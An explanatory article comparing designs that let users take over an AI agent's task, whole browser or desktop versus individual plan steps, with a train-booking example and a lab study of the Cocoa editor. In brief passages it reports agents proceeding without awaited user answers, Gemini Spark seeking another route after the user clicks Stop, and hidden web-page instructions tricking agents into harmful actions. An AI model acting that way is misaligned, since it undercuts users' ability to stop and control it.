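# Human takeover of AI agent tasks: controlling the whole environment or individual workflow steps

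## What it means to take over an agent's task

Human takeover is the transfer of work from an AI agent to its user while a task is under way. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through many actions, observing the result of each before choosing the next. Agents book travel, edit spreadsheets and search the scientific literature, and a single task may take minutes or hours. During that time the user may spot a mistake, need to supply a password, or prefer to make a choice themselves. Some designs then give the user control of the whole browser or desktop the agent was using. Others let the user do one step of the agent's plan and leave the rest to the agent, or ask only for a single input or decision.

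The choice of design determines what the user can do when something goes wrong. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 695 publicly reported incidents with deployed AI systems. They concluded that what a person can know, see, stop and undo depends critically on how the interaction is set up, not only on the underlying model.

### The loop, the environment and the plan

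An agent works in a loop. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes this loop for the model behind Operator, an agent with its own web browser that OpenAI released in January 2025. The model receives a screenshot, reasons about what to do next based on earlier screenshots and actions, and then clicks, scrolls or types. It repeats these steps until it judges the task complete or needs something from the user.

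The model does not operate the browser directly. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use*, the model returns a list of actions, and a separate program carries them out in order before sending back a new screenshot. The model receives no new screenshot while the actions run. That interval can be long, because OpenAI recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model write code to operate the interface, and one piece of code can contain many actions, loops and conditions.

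The environment is the browser, desktop, files or document in which the agent acts. The plan is the set of steps the agent intends to take, and a single step, such as "find trains after 5 pm", may require many clicks. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype of the same name, in which the plan is a list of instructions in ordinary language that the user can edit before the agent starts work.

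An agent's plan can differ from what the agent has done in the environment. The plan may correctly read "find trains on Friday" while the agent has clicked on Saturday in the website's calendar. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the general point that a user who approves a high-level plan has no way to catch an error in the details of a low-level action. Conversely, someone who watches only the browser sees each click but may not know which step it serves or what the agent intends to do next.

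### A train booking in ten steps

Suppose a user in Leeds asks an agent to book a train to London on Friday after 5 pm, and to tell the friend who will meet the train when it arrives. The agent writes this plan:

1. Open the rail company's website.
2. Enter the stations and the date.
3. Find trains after 5 pm.
4. Compare prices and journey times.
5. Choose a train.
6. Sign in to the user's account.
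7. Fill in the passenger's details.
8. Choose a seat.
9. Pay.
10. Email the arrival time to the friend.

Up to step 8, the user or the agent can go back and change anything. Step 10 is an irreversible action, meaning no later action can undo it. A second email can correct the first but can't unsend it. Step 9 is also irreversible if the ticket is nonrefundable.

The mildest intervention is an interruption, which pauses or stops the agent without the user doing any of its work. With a confirmation, the agent asks for a yes or no before an action and, if the user agrees, carries it out itself. OpenAI aimed for Operator's model to ask before finalizing any action that affects the state of the world, such as completing a purchase or sending an email (*Operator System Card*, 2025). If an agent asks only after taking an irreversible action, the user has received a notification and has no control,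 as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* puts it.

Watch mode requires the user to be present while the agent works. OpenAI introduced it for websites where mistakes may do more harm, such as email services. On these sites, Operator paused when the user became inactive or left the page, and the user could resume the task on returning. OpenAI kept the mode when it merged Operator into its successor, ChatGPT agent, in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), once the agent was using its visual browser in a sensitive context, such as a signed-in bank account, watch mode stayed on for the rest of the run.

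In a takeover, the user does part of the agent's task. In environment takeover, the user directly operates the agent's browser, desktop or other environment while the agent waits. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) calls this takeover mode. Users could take control of the remote browser at any point, and OpenAI trained Operator to ask them to do so for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs. Operator did not collect or screenshot what users entered while they were in control. In step takeover, the user performs a named step of the plan, or rewrites its output, and the agent does the other steps. Handback is the return of control from the user to the agent.

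In the train booking, the forms look like this:

| Form | What the user does | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption | Presses pause at step 4, having seen Saturday's trains on the screen | Waits for an instruction |
| Confirmation | Reads the train, the seat and the price before step 9, and answers yes | Pays |
| Watch mode | Keeps the mail page open and watches step 10 | Writes and sends the email, and pauses if the user leaves |
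| Environment takeover | Takes the mouse and keyboard at step 6 and types the password | Waits |
| Step takeover | Claims step 5 and picks the 18:03 from the list that the agent has compiled | Does the other nine steps |
| Handback | Returns the browser after signing in | Continues with step 7 |

### The study of 22 interfaces

The distinction between taking over an agent's environment and taking over individual workflow steps comes from *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025). To find out which parts of an agent's interface a regulator might one day require, the researchers started by examining existing designs.

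They collected 22 systems from research papers, product releases and open-source projects. Each system had to meet four criteria: public availability (or detailed public documentation), continuous interaction through a graphical or command-line interface, work in two or more action-taking steps, and the use of tools or the execution of actions. The collection leans towards software development, with six coding tools. It also includes five general productivity systems and four browser agents, along with a few systems for science, design, data analysis and other work. Three of the authors divided the systems among themselves. They read the papers, watched the demonstrations and tried the systems directly where they could. They took screenshots of individual interface elements, labelled each with its function, and grouped the labels on a shared whiteboard. After weekly discussions they arrived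 at six patterns:

- visible thoughts, plans and actions
- mechanisms for control transfer
- watch mode
- rules that the user can set for the agent
- agent memory that the user can inspect and edit
- sandboxes, which are closed-off areas for agents with low-level control of a computer

Feng, Kim and colleagues divide the control transfer pattern into interruption and takeover. They say that a user may take over the task environment, as in Operator and the research browser Orca, or steps in the agent's workflow, as in Cocoa, a document editor for researchers. In the screenshots they reproduce, an Operator user hovers over the virtual browser to take control of it, whereas a Cocoa user flips a switch that assigns a step to the user or the agent. They add that the designer of any such control must decide whether an agent interrupted partway through a step aborts at once or finishes the step.

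This study is a catalogue of designs and supports only modest conclusions. It presents its six patterns as a starting point, not a complete list. It did not include observations of people using the systems, so it cannot show whether any of the controls work well in practice. It also does not count how many of the 22 systems show each pattern. Some of the products are no longer available. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* now directs users to ChatGPT Work, a newer product whose agent has a browser in the cloud.

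Feng, Kim and colleagues write that Operator and ChatGPT agent stop taking screenshots when they enter watch mode, but OpenAI's documents attach that protection to takeover. The help page for ChatGPT agent states that the system captures no screenshots while the user controls the browser, and none of OpenAI's descriptions of watch mode mentions such a pause. This is probably because the agent is still working in watch mode, and an agent that navigates by screenshots could not continue without them. The confusion may have arisen because the study defines watch mode by both user supervision and limited collection of sensitive information. In OpenAI's products, the user supervises the agent in watch mode, but screenshots stop in takeover mode so that the agent doesn't see what the user types.

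### How takeovers vary

One way takeovers differ is in how much the user controls. A user who takes over the browser to sign in at step 6 can also correct the date or change the train before giving it back, whereas a user who claims step 5 can only choose the train. An even smaller request is for a single input, which the user supplies without operating the browser. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the help page for the newer product, describes a secure sign-in form that sends the username and password directly to the remote browser without showing them to the model.

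The difference between taking over the environment and taking over a step is clearest when the agent's plan is displayed separately from the place where the work happens. In *Cocoa* (Feng, August and colleagues, 2026), the plan sits inside the document the researcher is writing, so a user who takes over a step is already where the work happens. On a rail website, however, the user needs to see the seat map to take over step 8. Either the agent must copy the map into its own interface and enter the user's answer on the website, or the user must briefly take control of the browser.

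Takeovers also differ in who starts them. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a platform for testing agents on professional software such as AutoCAD and Photoshop, has a mode for each case. In the human-initiated mode, an expert watches the agent in real time and takes control after seeing a critical error, a serious deviation or a potentially irreversible action. In the agent-initiated mode, the agent has an extra action for requesting help, and it must explain why it needs help and exactly what assistance it needs. Many products combine the two. ChatGPT's cloud browser asks the user to take over when it gets stuck, but users can also request control in the chat and receive a link to the browser. Either kind of takeover depends on whoever starts it recognizing that the agent needs help.

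A user who takes over may or may not give control back to the agent. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people doing 400 web tasks together with an agent. They treat each unbroken run of human actions as one intervention, and count it as handed back if the agent takes at least one action afterward. In the train booking, a user who pays at step 9 has handed back control if the agent then writes the email, but not if the user writes it too. A user's handback rate is the share of their interventions that are handed back. Some participants stepped in rarely and late, and then tended to keep control and finish the task themselves. Others made short, early interventions and consistently gave control back. An intervention that covers only the last step counts as not handed back, even though nothing remained for the agent to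 do.

If control returns to the agent, it has to find out what changed. In *ProSoftArena*, the agent continues from the environment as the expert left it. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026) notes that CowPilot, the web agent Guo and colleagues used, also takes the user's actions into account when it resumes.

Some agents don't allow takeover. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents by the role that remains for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A collaborator can edit the plan, claim parts of the work and take control at any time. A consultant may have no way to take control and has to message the agent instead. An approver is involved only when the agent needs a sign-off, a credential or help when it is stuck, and an observer has only an emergency off-switch. Environment takeover and step takeover both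 belong to the collaborator's role, while confirmation is typical of the approver's. The paper argues that developers can choose among these roles regardless of the agent's abilities. One product may also span several roles. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry records that users could take over and hand back control, that the agent could ask for feedback, and that in some cases it went ahead without an answer.

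### Three positions

Some designers let the user take over the agent's whole environment, while others let the user control individual steps of the plan. A third approach offers both and tries to ask for the user's help less often. Magentic-UI takes this approach. Mozannar and colleagues describe an employee who uses it to book a shuttle to work. She corrects the booking link and the pick-up point in the plan, takes over the browser to choose a different seat, enters her payment information when the agent asks her to, and approves the booking. To interrupt the user as little as possible, the designers instructed the system to ask for clarification or help only after its other agents had failed.

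The positions differ on oversight, human effort and recovery. Oversight is the user's ability to see what the agent is doing and to stop a mistake before it takes effect. Human effort includes the time the user spends doing the work and the attention needed to watch, answer questions and decide whether to step in. Recovery is what happens after a mistake. It may start from a checkpoint, which is a saved state of the task, and it often requires replanning, which means rewriting the remaining steps after something has changed. Wang and colleagues found failures of both oversight and recovery in their incident reports and classify them separately. In some cases users could not tell what the agent was doing, in others an attempt to stop it or take over did not restore human control, and in others nobody could undo the result. The reports cover only failures that became public, so they do not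 show how common any of these are.

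## The case for taking control of the whole environment

Environment takeover gives the user every control the software already has. On a rail website, the user can add a railcard, compare fares or abandon the booking, even if the agent's designers did not foresee any of these choices.

The user also doesn't have to read a plan. If the website's calendar shows Saturday and the user wants Friday, they click Friday. They don't have to work out which step went wrong, describe the correction in a message and check whether the agent has understood it. The controls are familiar too. Skyvern, which makes browser automation software, lets users take control of the agent's browser and type, click and close pop-ups as they would in their own Chrome window.

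Takeover is most valuable when something unplanned happens. Step 6 of the train booking is "Sign in to the user's account". At that point, the website may send a code to the user's phone, show a CAPTCHA and then cover the page with an offer for a loyalty card. An agent that writes its plan in advance is unlikely to list all of these. Cloudflare, which hosts browsers for developers' agents, said in its July 2026 announcement *Browser Run adds structured handoff for Human in the Loop* that a single login page or unexpected prompt can make a long run fail. With takeover, the user deals with the interruption in the same browser session, and the agent keeps its work from steps 1 to 5.

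Some actions call for a person even when the agent could do them. Gemini in Chrome, a browser agent, may ask the user to take over to finalize a payment, accept terms of service or create an account, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. The user has to keep to the terms even if the agent clicks "I accept". Taking over also lets the user type a password directly into the web page instead of putting it in the chat, where the model would read it.

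However, a user who takes over can do only what the environment allows. Some websites block ChatGPT's cloud browser but work normally in the user's own. Taking control may not help, because the website is blocking the browser itself. OpenAI advises users to try another website or open the page in their own browser.

### How control passes to the user and back

Suppose the agent has reached step 6 and the rail company has just texted the user a code. Takeover starts when the user presses a button, such as Skyvern's "Take Control", or when the agent asks for help. Bytebot is an agent that operates a whole desktop. When it detects that it can't do something, it sets the task's status to "needs help", which turns on takeover automatically, according to Bytebot's *Takeover Mode*.

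The agent then pauses. Both the model that chooses the actions and the program that carries them out have to stop. If only the model stopped, the program could keep carrying out actions the model had already listed, such as clicks, after the user had taken the mouse.

The system must also block the agent's input until the user has finished. Otherwise, the agent could click on another part of the page while the user was typing the code. One solution gives the agent and the user separate connections to the browser. In the browser service from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, each session has one connection for automated commands and another for a person's live view. LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building agents, has one command for this service that pauses the automation while a person works through the live view, and another that returns control to the agent.

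If the browser runs on a remote computer, the user also needs to see its screen. According to AWS's *Live View*, each AWS session starts a dedicated server that streams the browser to the user and lets them interact with it in real time. The user can reach the stream through a link. LlamaIndex's links expire after five minutes, which limits how long anyone else could use one.

The user types the code and gives the browser back. These systems wait for a signal that the user has finished, because a user who has stopped typing may only be looking for their phone. Skyvern's users click "Release Control". In Gemini Agent, which works in a remote browser, users tap "End control" and then "Resume", according to Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*. People can forget to give the signal, and if a Bytebot user leaves the task's page without releasing control, the task stays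 stuck in takeover mode.

The agent now needs to look at the environment again, because its last screenshot shows a sign-in page that is no longer there. Skyvern's agent continues from the current state of the page. In the train booking, the agent would see that the user had signed in and then fill in the passenger's details. If the user had also changed the date on an earlier page, the agent could miss the change unless the new date appeared on the current page.

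### OpenAI's designs from Operator to ChatGPT Work

When OpenAI launched Operator, it said the agent would hand control back to the user if it got stuck. But Futurism quoted an early user who complained that Operator hadn't asked for help when it clearly needed to. One complaint can't show how common the problem was, but it illustrates why users need a button to take control themselves, even when the agent hasn't recognized that it needs help.

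ChatGPT agent worked on a virtual computer with a visual browser, a text-based browser for simpler searches and a terminal for running commands, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025). Users could follow its work through an on-screen narration and interrupt any of it. OpenAI described takeover only for the browser, however, so control of the "whole environment" meant control of the part that a person could see and click on.

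Users also took over the browser to log ChatGPT agent in to their accounts. The agent could read information from services such as Gmail through connectors, which link ChatGPT directly to other services, but it could take actions on those services' websites only after the user logged in. OpenAI did not count these logins toward the monthly message limit, which was 40 on the Plus plan.

Takeover kept the password from the model, but the agent could still use the account after the user returned the browser. OpenAI warned that malicious instructions hidden in a web page could trick the agent into taking a harmful action on a site where the user had logged in. In ChatGPT Work's cloud browser, a login also remains available for future tasks until it expires or the user clears it, so a brief takeover can expand what the agent is able to do long afterward.

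OpenAI designed the newer cloud browser for tasks that continue after the user has closed the conversation or turned off their computer. The user may not be watching when a CAPTCHA appears, so the agent has to ask them to return and take over on their phone or computer.

A user who wants control sooner has to ask for a takeover link in the chat, which takes longer than taking over a browser already on the screen. If the agent is about to make a mistake, stopping the task is probably better, as OpenAI recommends when ChatGPT opens the wrong site or uses incorrect information. The link is better suited to an agent that is already waiting.

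Users of ChatGPT Work can now enter most passwords in a secure sign-in form, which leaves takeover for obstacles that the form can't handle. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, a reviewer used an iPhone to sign in to Apple's dashboard for affiliate links, and the site showed a CAPTCHA. The reviewer took over, got past it after several challenges, and let the agent collect and analyze the requested data. On other attempts the takeover screen froze. The successful attempt is still a good example of what takeover is for, because the agent could do all the analysis but needed a person to get past the CAPTCHA.

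### What the agent learns while the user is in control

Bytebot chose to record takeovers, but OpenAI chose to stop ChatGPT agent's screenshots during them, reasoning that the model did not need data such as passwords and that it was safer for the model never to see them.

The agent loses very little information under this rule when the user takes over for a login, because the next page shows whether the user has signed in. It can lose more in other work. Suppose the user takes over at step 5, looks at several trains and picks the 18:03 because it has a quiet coach. The agent can see that the user selected the 18:03, but not which trains the user rejected or why. If the 18:03 sells out before step 9, the agent has to guess which train the user would want instead.

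The rule also applies only during the takeover. Once the user returns control, the agent starts taking screenshots again, and the first one can show anything still on the page. A user who leaves a half-completed payment form open may reveal the details they took over to protect.

It isn't clear whether OpenAI applies the same rule to the cloud browser. Its current help page includes a privacy promise about the secure sign-in form but no equivalent one about what users type during a manual takeover.

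During a takeover, Bytebot records each of the user's clicks, drags, scrolls and key presses in the same format as the agent's own actions. It also captures the screen before and after each action, so users can work at their normal speed.

This lets users teach the agent by demonstration. In one of Bytebot's examples, the user takes control, finds the invoices section of a company's vendor portal, explains in the chat what they are clicking on, and asks Bytebot to repeat the process. In the train booking, a user could show the agent where to find the website's hidden box for a company discount code. If the agent did not observe this step, it would detect only that the price had fallen.

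The disadvantage is that the record can include passwords and other private information. Bytebot warns users not to enter anything during a takeover that they don't want in a screenshot. For logins and for installing programs, it offers a separate Desktop tab, where it records nothing. The tab works well for logins the user expects, but it is less convenient when a website requires a password mid-task, which is one of the main reasons to take over.

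A complete log of clicks still leaves out the user's reasons. A user who clicks the third train in a list might be choosing the cheapest one or the first one after six. Bytebot claims that its agent understands and learns from everything the user does, but it also tells users to explain their clicks in the chat and to ask the agent afterward for a summary of what it learned. Checking that summary is important because Bytebot gives no figures on how often the agent can repeat a task after one demonstration.

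OpenAI's policy for its Chrome extension falls between these two. According to OKDIARIO's *ChatGPT ya puede controlar tus pestañas de Chrome* (2026), the company says it keeps no separate log of what the extension does and retains only what enters the conversation, such as screenshots, summaries and text that ChatGPT has read. However, Clubic's *ChatGPT peut désormais interagir avec vos onglets de Chrome, Edge, Opera* reports that the Chrome store listing says the extension handles user activity data, including clicks, scrolling and keystrokes. Both statements can be true, since software can handle data without keeping a full record of it. But neither makes clear whether ChatGPT can see what users type when they step in to help.

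### Cloudflare's handoff for developers

Products such as ChatGPT come with a takeover button. Developers who build their own agents have to provide one, and Cloudflare sells a ready-made version in its Browser Run service. The service hosts browsers that a developer's script can control, with or without an AI model choosing the actions. Cloudflare says that instead of failing at a login page or an unexpected problem, an agent can ask a person to solve it and hand back control.

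The procedure in Cloudflare's *Human in the Loop* has five stages:

1. The script reaches a page it can't get past, such as GitHub's login page.
2. It requests a link to Live View, which is a live stream of the browser, and sends the link to a person by email, Slack or some other route.
3. It sends a handoff command with written instructions and, if the developer wishes, a time limit. Then it waits.
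4. The person opens the link, does the work in the browser and selects "Done" or "Failed".
5. Cloudflare notifies the script of the result, and the script either continues or deals with the failure.

Cloudflare introduced the handoff command in July 2026. In April, an earlier version of Cloudflare's *Human in the Loop* described a simpler method, which developers can still use. The script shares the link, then repeatedly checks the page for a sign that the person has finished. On GitHub, for example, it can check a hidden field that stays empty until someone logs in.

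This method requires the developer to know in advance what success will look like. That is easy enough for a login but difficult for an unexpected prompt. With the newer command, the person decides when the work is finished. They can also report that they couldn't do it, perhaps because they don't have an account, so the script doesn't have to wait to time out.

The person who takes over may not be the one who gave the agent its task. A company could send the links to whichever employee is on duty, who may know nothing about what the agent has done so far. Not having to read a plan therefore helps only if the instructions are good. Cloudflare recommends specific instructions. In one of its examples, the person reviews the items in a shopping cart and selects "Done" if they approve the purchase, or "Failed" with a reason if they don't. This handoff serves as a confirmation, but the person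 sees the real cart and could correct it before answering.

Cloudflare (2026) demonstrated takeover with an agent that searches Amazon and chooses a product by itself. The agent asks a person for help only when it needs to log in to buy the product.

The browser must also stay open while the agent waits. Developers using Cloudflare can give the person up to 30 minutes or set no limit. The link has a separate limit, which is five minutes by default and can be extended to an hour. In Cloudflare's GitHub example, the script waits for ten minutes but the link lasts for only five, so someone who first sees the message after seven minutes would find the link expired while the script was still waiting.

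Browser Use, another service for developers, closes a session after 15 minutes without activity and limits every session to four hours. Once a session closes, its browser no longer exists, so the user can no longer take over the task there. According to Browser Use's *Human in the loop*, a developer whose user needs more time can keep the session open by sending the agent a trivial task, such as "wait".

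### Orca and work across many pages

Cloudflare's handoff gives the person a single browser tab, which is enough for a login page but less suitable for research across many websites. A user comparing trains, coaches and flights may need a dozen pages, and a live view of the agent's current page shows little of that work.

Orca, the research browser that Feng, Kim and colleagues grouped with Operator, addresses this problem by placing web pages together in a shared workspace, whereas conventional browsers show only one tab at a time. The user and the AI can both open pages, operate them and organize what they find. The user directs the exploration, and the AI takes over some of the repetitive work across pages.

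Takeover therefore works differently in Orca than in Operator, where the user and the agent take turns with one browser. An Orca user is already working in the environment and can deal with a page directly while keeping the others in view. This design suits tasks in which people discover what they want by looking around. It is less useful to someone who has delegated a booking and hopes to hear nothing until the agent has finished.

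### Where the agent's environment runs

The environment can be on a remote computer or on the user's own. Its location affects which accounts the agent can use and how the user takes over. The table compares four current products.

| Environment | Example | Accounts and apps the agent can use | How the user takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote browser | Cloud browser in ChatGPT Work | Accounts the user has signed in to in that browser | Opens a link and operates the remote browser |
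| The user's own browser | ChatGPT's Chrome extension | Accounts the user is already signed in to, on sites they allow | Goes to the agent's tab and works there |
| Browser panel beside the task | Claude Cowork | Accounts the user has signed in to in the panel or imported | Works in the panel, for example to sign in |
| Background window | Gemini for Mac | Apps the user has allowed | Can pause the agent and approve actions, but Google describes no direct control of the window |

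A remote browser keeps the agent away from the user's open tabs, saved passwords and existing logins. It also lets the agent keep working while the user's computer is off. But because the browser starts without logins, the agent needs the user's help more often. Google says that when Gemini uses a remote browser and a website requires a sign-in, the task stops until the user takes over. The controls are also less familiar than they look, because a remote browser can lack the user's usual setup. ChatGPT's cloud browser has none of the user's saved passwords or extensions, so someone whose browser usually fills in their password may have to look it up.

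The user's own browser has the opposite strengths. Engadget's *ChatGPT can now look at your Chrome tabs to do tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI updated its Chrome extension in October 2026 so that ChatGPT Work can send messages and fill out forms in the user's tabs. The user is often already signed in, which removes a common reason for takeover. When the agent does need help, the user can go straight to the tab without a video stream or link.

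OpenAI says the extension works in the background and never takes control of the user's active browsing session, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT gagne de nouveaux pouvoirs sur Chrome, votre productivité va décoller*. A related extension for OpenAI's coding product puts its work in separate tab groups and asks the user to take over when needed, according to the *Codex* store listing. Google makes the transfer more explicit in Gemini in Chrome, where the user clicks "Take over task" on the agent's tab and later "Give back task" in the chat.

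Users can also arrange a takeover in advance. In one of OpenAI's suggested prompts, the user asks ChatGPT to fill out a registration form and "stop before submitting" (NDTV Profit, *ChatGPT Can Now Fill Out Forms And Send Messages In Chrome*, 2026). The user can then correct the form and submit it. The same instruction would work before step 9 of the train booking, and because the form is in the user's own browser, they could pay with a card saved there.

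The drawback of this convenience is that the agent works among the user's real accounts. OpenAI's extension asks for permission before using each new website, but users can choose to allow all websites. If the agent makes a mistake or follows a malicious instruction, it may already be signed in to the user's email.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for delegating longer tasks to its Claude models, has a browser in a panel beside the task, so the user can watch without switching windows. According to Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*, this browser is separate from the user's own, but the user can import logins one site at a time or sign in directly in the panel. Claude can use those logins in later sessions on the same computer.

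Anthropic describes no button that pauses Claude while the user works in the panel. It advises users to stop the task if something looks wrong. The browser is also part of the desktop app, even though the Cowork session runs in the cloud. A user who is out can keep giving Claude instructions from a phone, but the panel they might need to work in is on their computer at home.

The ChatGPT desktop app has a similar panel, in which the user and ChatGPT see the same page and ChatGPT can wait while the user signs in. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* also describes a milder alternative to takeover, in which the user marks part of a page and attaches a comment, such as a requested change, for ChatGPT to address. This avoids a transfer of control, but the user has to rely on the agent to understand the comment.

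In November 2026, Google let its Gemini app for Mac operate desktop programs. Google's *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* describes an isolated background window with a live preview in the chat. The agent and the user don't compete for the mouse, so the user can keep doing other work. The user can also watch each step, pause the agent at any time and approve important actions.

Gemini also pauses for logins and payments, according to Appleosophy's *Google’s Gemini App for Mac Can Now Control Desktop Apps*, which summarizes a Bloomberg report. Pausing lets the user decide, but to take over, the user would need to operate the background window or do the work in the same program on their own screen. In the second case, the agent would have to find out what had changed outside its window.

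Desktop agents can offer a direct takeover too. OpenWork, whose agent also controls Mac apps, shows the user the app's window with three buttons. "Take over" pauses the agent's input, "Continue" returns control to the agent, and "Stop" ends the task.

Some agents can move between environments during a task, so taking control of one environment does not guarantee control of the task. Gemini Spark, another of Google's agents, can work in the user's Chrome and switch to a remote browser if the user closes their computer. If the user clicks "Stop" in Chrome's side panel, Gemini looks for another way to continue. It may open the remote browser, use a different tool or abandon the task. To cancel the task completely, the user has to click "Stop" in Gemini Spark's text box.

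## The case for taking control of individual steps

With step takeover, users can decide before the agent begins which parts of a task they will do themselves. Someone who cares which train they catch can claim step 5 of the train booking. They don't have to watch steps 1 to 4, because the agent will stop when it reaches step 5. This works whether the agent is then using the user's own browser or a remote one.

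Feng and colleagues argue for this design in their paper on Cocoa, the document editor for researchers. They write that attempts to interrupt or take control of a running agent "are reactive and rely on persistent awareness of where the agent has erred". A takeover button doesn't help someone who is answering email when the agent selects Saturday. Having the agent ask for help solves only part of the problem, because the agent then decides what to ask and when.

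They also argue that planning ahead can save money. Every step an agent performs costs money and makes the user wait. If a step is quick for a person, or too hard for the agent to do well, the user can do it instead of paying for a poor attempt.

A plan also lets the user look for risks before the agent acts. The user can handle a step that involves passwords, even if the agent is capable of it. An agent could instead work out one step at a time and ask for approval at each, but Feng and colleagues warn that people who only give approval may stop paying attention.

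Some users want to keep work that an agent could do well. Before building Cocoa, the researchers interviewed nine PhD students about documents from their own projects. The students wanted help finding and understanding papers but preferred to do the higher-level reasoning and synthesis themselves. One said their ideas came from reading and "playing around with things." Another worried about losing a sense of ownership if an AI system made the important decisions.

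Users of browser agents can also keep steps for themselves by adding "stop before submitting" to their instructions, but they have to guess in advance where the agent will need to stop. A plan lists the steps, so users can see which ones they could do themselves.

### How Cocoa works

Cocoa borrows from computational notebooks, documents that hold a program in separate blocks. A data scientist runs one block, looks at the result, then runs the next. In Cocoa, each block is a step of the agent's plan. The agent uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model and can search and summarize millions of papers through Semantic Scholar, an academic database.

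The user highlights a question in their document. The agent reads the whole document for context and proposes several plans. The user picks one, which appears in the document as a bulleted list. They can rewrite, add or delete steps as they would in any other list, or ask the agent to suggest alternatives to a single step.

Cocoa initially divides the steps between the agent and the user based on the preferences of the nine students. The user can then reassign any step.

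The user can run the plan in two ways. In continuous execution, the agent keeps going until it reaches a user step or the end of the plan. In stepwise execution, it stops after every step so that the user can check the result. The user can switch modes during a run by clicking "Run remaining" or "Pause after this step".

The pause button lets the current step finish. That is acceptable for a literature search, since the worst result is a bad list of papers. It would be a poor way to stop step 9 of the train booking, because the agent would pay before it paused.

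In Cocoa, the user can click on a step's result to edit it in a sidebar. The result can be papers, authors, topics, short items such as search queries, or ordinary text. The user can delete an irrelevant paper or add one that the agent missed, and the following steps use the corrected list. If the agent can't complete a step, for example because it found no papers, Cocoa alerts the user, who can do the step or tell the agent to try again.

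Editing one step can make later steps meaningless. Suppose step 2 produces a few papers and step 3 searches for similar ones. If the user changes step 2 to produce a list of prominent authors, step 3 has no papers to start from. Cocoa detects the conflict and replaces the later steps with new ones. Some people who tried it wanted to keep the old steps, because the results could still be useful.

Cocoa doesn't let users run steps out of order, because a later step may need the output of an earlier one. Feng and colleagues note that running blocks out of order is a well-known source of trouble in computational notebooks. Users can rerun an earlier step, but they can't skip to step 4 while step 3 is unfinished, even if they know the two are unrelated.

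### One plan from start to finish

Feng and colleagues demonstrate the system with a fictional researcher, Nora, who wants to know about new ways for AI agents to obtain feedback from people. Her session goes roughly like this:

1. Nora highlights the question and chooses a plan that starts with a list of topics, because she can then adjust the direction before the agent looks for papers.
2. She deletes a summary step that seems irrelevant and adds another step at the end. She leaves the searches to the agent, since they take a lot of effort and carry little risk. She assigns herself step 2, which is to choose a few papers for the agent to search outwards from.
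3. She clicks "Run all". The agent lists the topics, then stops at step 2 and highlights it in orange.
4. Nora reviews the topics, finds some papers through the sidebar and adds a few that a collaborator once recommended to her.
5. The agent searches for more papers. Nora removes a couple that are too old and come from a less relevant venue.
6. She notices an interesting author, rewrites the next step to look for that author's work and runs it again. The agent then reruns the rest of the plan with the new papers.
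7. She finds the agent's account of the papers' common themes unsatisfying. She switches that step to herself, reads the papers, writes down her own conclusions and deletes the next step because it now repeats what she has done.

A user step can add information that the agent could not find by searching, such as the collaborator's recommendations, which existed only in Nora's memory. By claiming the step before the run, she made sure the agent would wait for them.

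In the last stage, by contrast, Nora takes over the analysis of themes only after seeing the agent's poor attempt, so this takeover is just as reactive as grabbing the mouse in Operator. It is less urgent because the bad analysis stays in a sidebar until she reads it and hasn't led to an action such as buying a ticket.

Her steps are also easy to divide because each one produces information. Nora can write a list of papers just as the agent can, and the next step can use either list. In the train booking, "find trains after 5 pm" also produces information, but "sign in to the user's account" produces a signed-in browser, which the user can't type into a sidebar. For that step, they would still need to take over the browser or use a secure sign-in form.

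### The lab study

Feng and colleagues tested whether this design helps researchers by comparing Cocoa with a chatbot between October and December 2024. They recruited 14 PhD students and two postdoctoral researchers in computer science and related fields, and each participant used both systems.

The chatbot ran on the same agent as Cocoa and had the same tools for searching papers. Participants placed it next to an ordinary document editor. They spent 25 minutes with each system, working on a different open question from their own projects each time. The researchers assigned the questions to the systems at random and varied which system came first. Participants thought aloud as they worked and rated each system on a five-point scale afterward.

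| Measure | Cocoa | Chatbot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerability, median rating | 4 | 3 | Significant, p = 0.005 |
| Ease of use, median rating | 4 | 4.5 | No significant difference |
| General utility, median rating | 3.5 | 3.5 | No significant difference |
| Time inspecting outputs | 33.6% | 54.1% | Significant, p < 0.001 |
| Time editing or completing outputs | 15.2% | 3.1% | Significant, p < 0.001 |
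| Time planning | 21.5% | 17.4% | No significant difference |

No participant rated Cocoa lower than the chatbot on steerability, which is how easily they felt they could direct the system towards doing something helpful. One explained that when a chatbot goes wrong there are no concrete steps to return to, whereas in Cocoa they could go back to a particular step and change it.

Participants therefore felt more in control but didn't find the results more useful. Feng and colleagues suggest that usefulness depended on factors outside their control, such as how much thought a participant had already given to the question. With 16 people, the study could also have missed a modest difference.

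Participants spent about eight minutes of the session looking over Cocoa's outputs, compared with more than thirteen for the chatbot's. They spent almost four minutes changing Cocoa's outputs, compared with less than one for the chatbot's. Because every session lasted 25 minutes, the study can't show whether Cocoa would have helped anyone finish sooner.

Participants completed 86 steps in Cocoa. They added 12 and deleted 4, and their changes caused Cocoa to rewrite the later steps 14 times. They also edited 28 steps, or 32.6%. This figure is from the paper's text; the table lists 36.5%, which doesn't match the total of 86. Each step produced an average of 12.9 items, such as papers or topics, and participants deleted 2.1 of them.

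Participants also reassigned 15 steps, or 17.4%. Many of these were probably handoffs to the agent rather than takeovers, since most participants switched all of their steps to the agent, including the higher-level ones that Cocoa had initially given to them. Some were curious to see how the agent would do, and one said there wasn't enough time to work on steps of their own.

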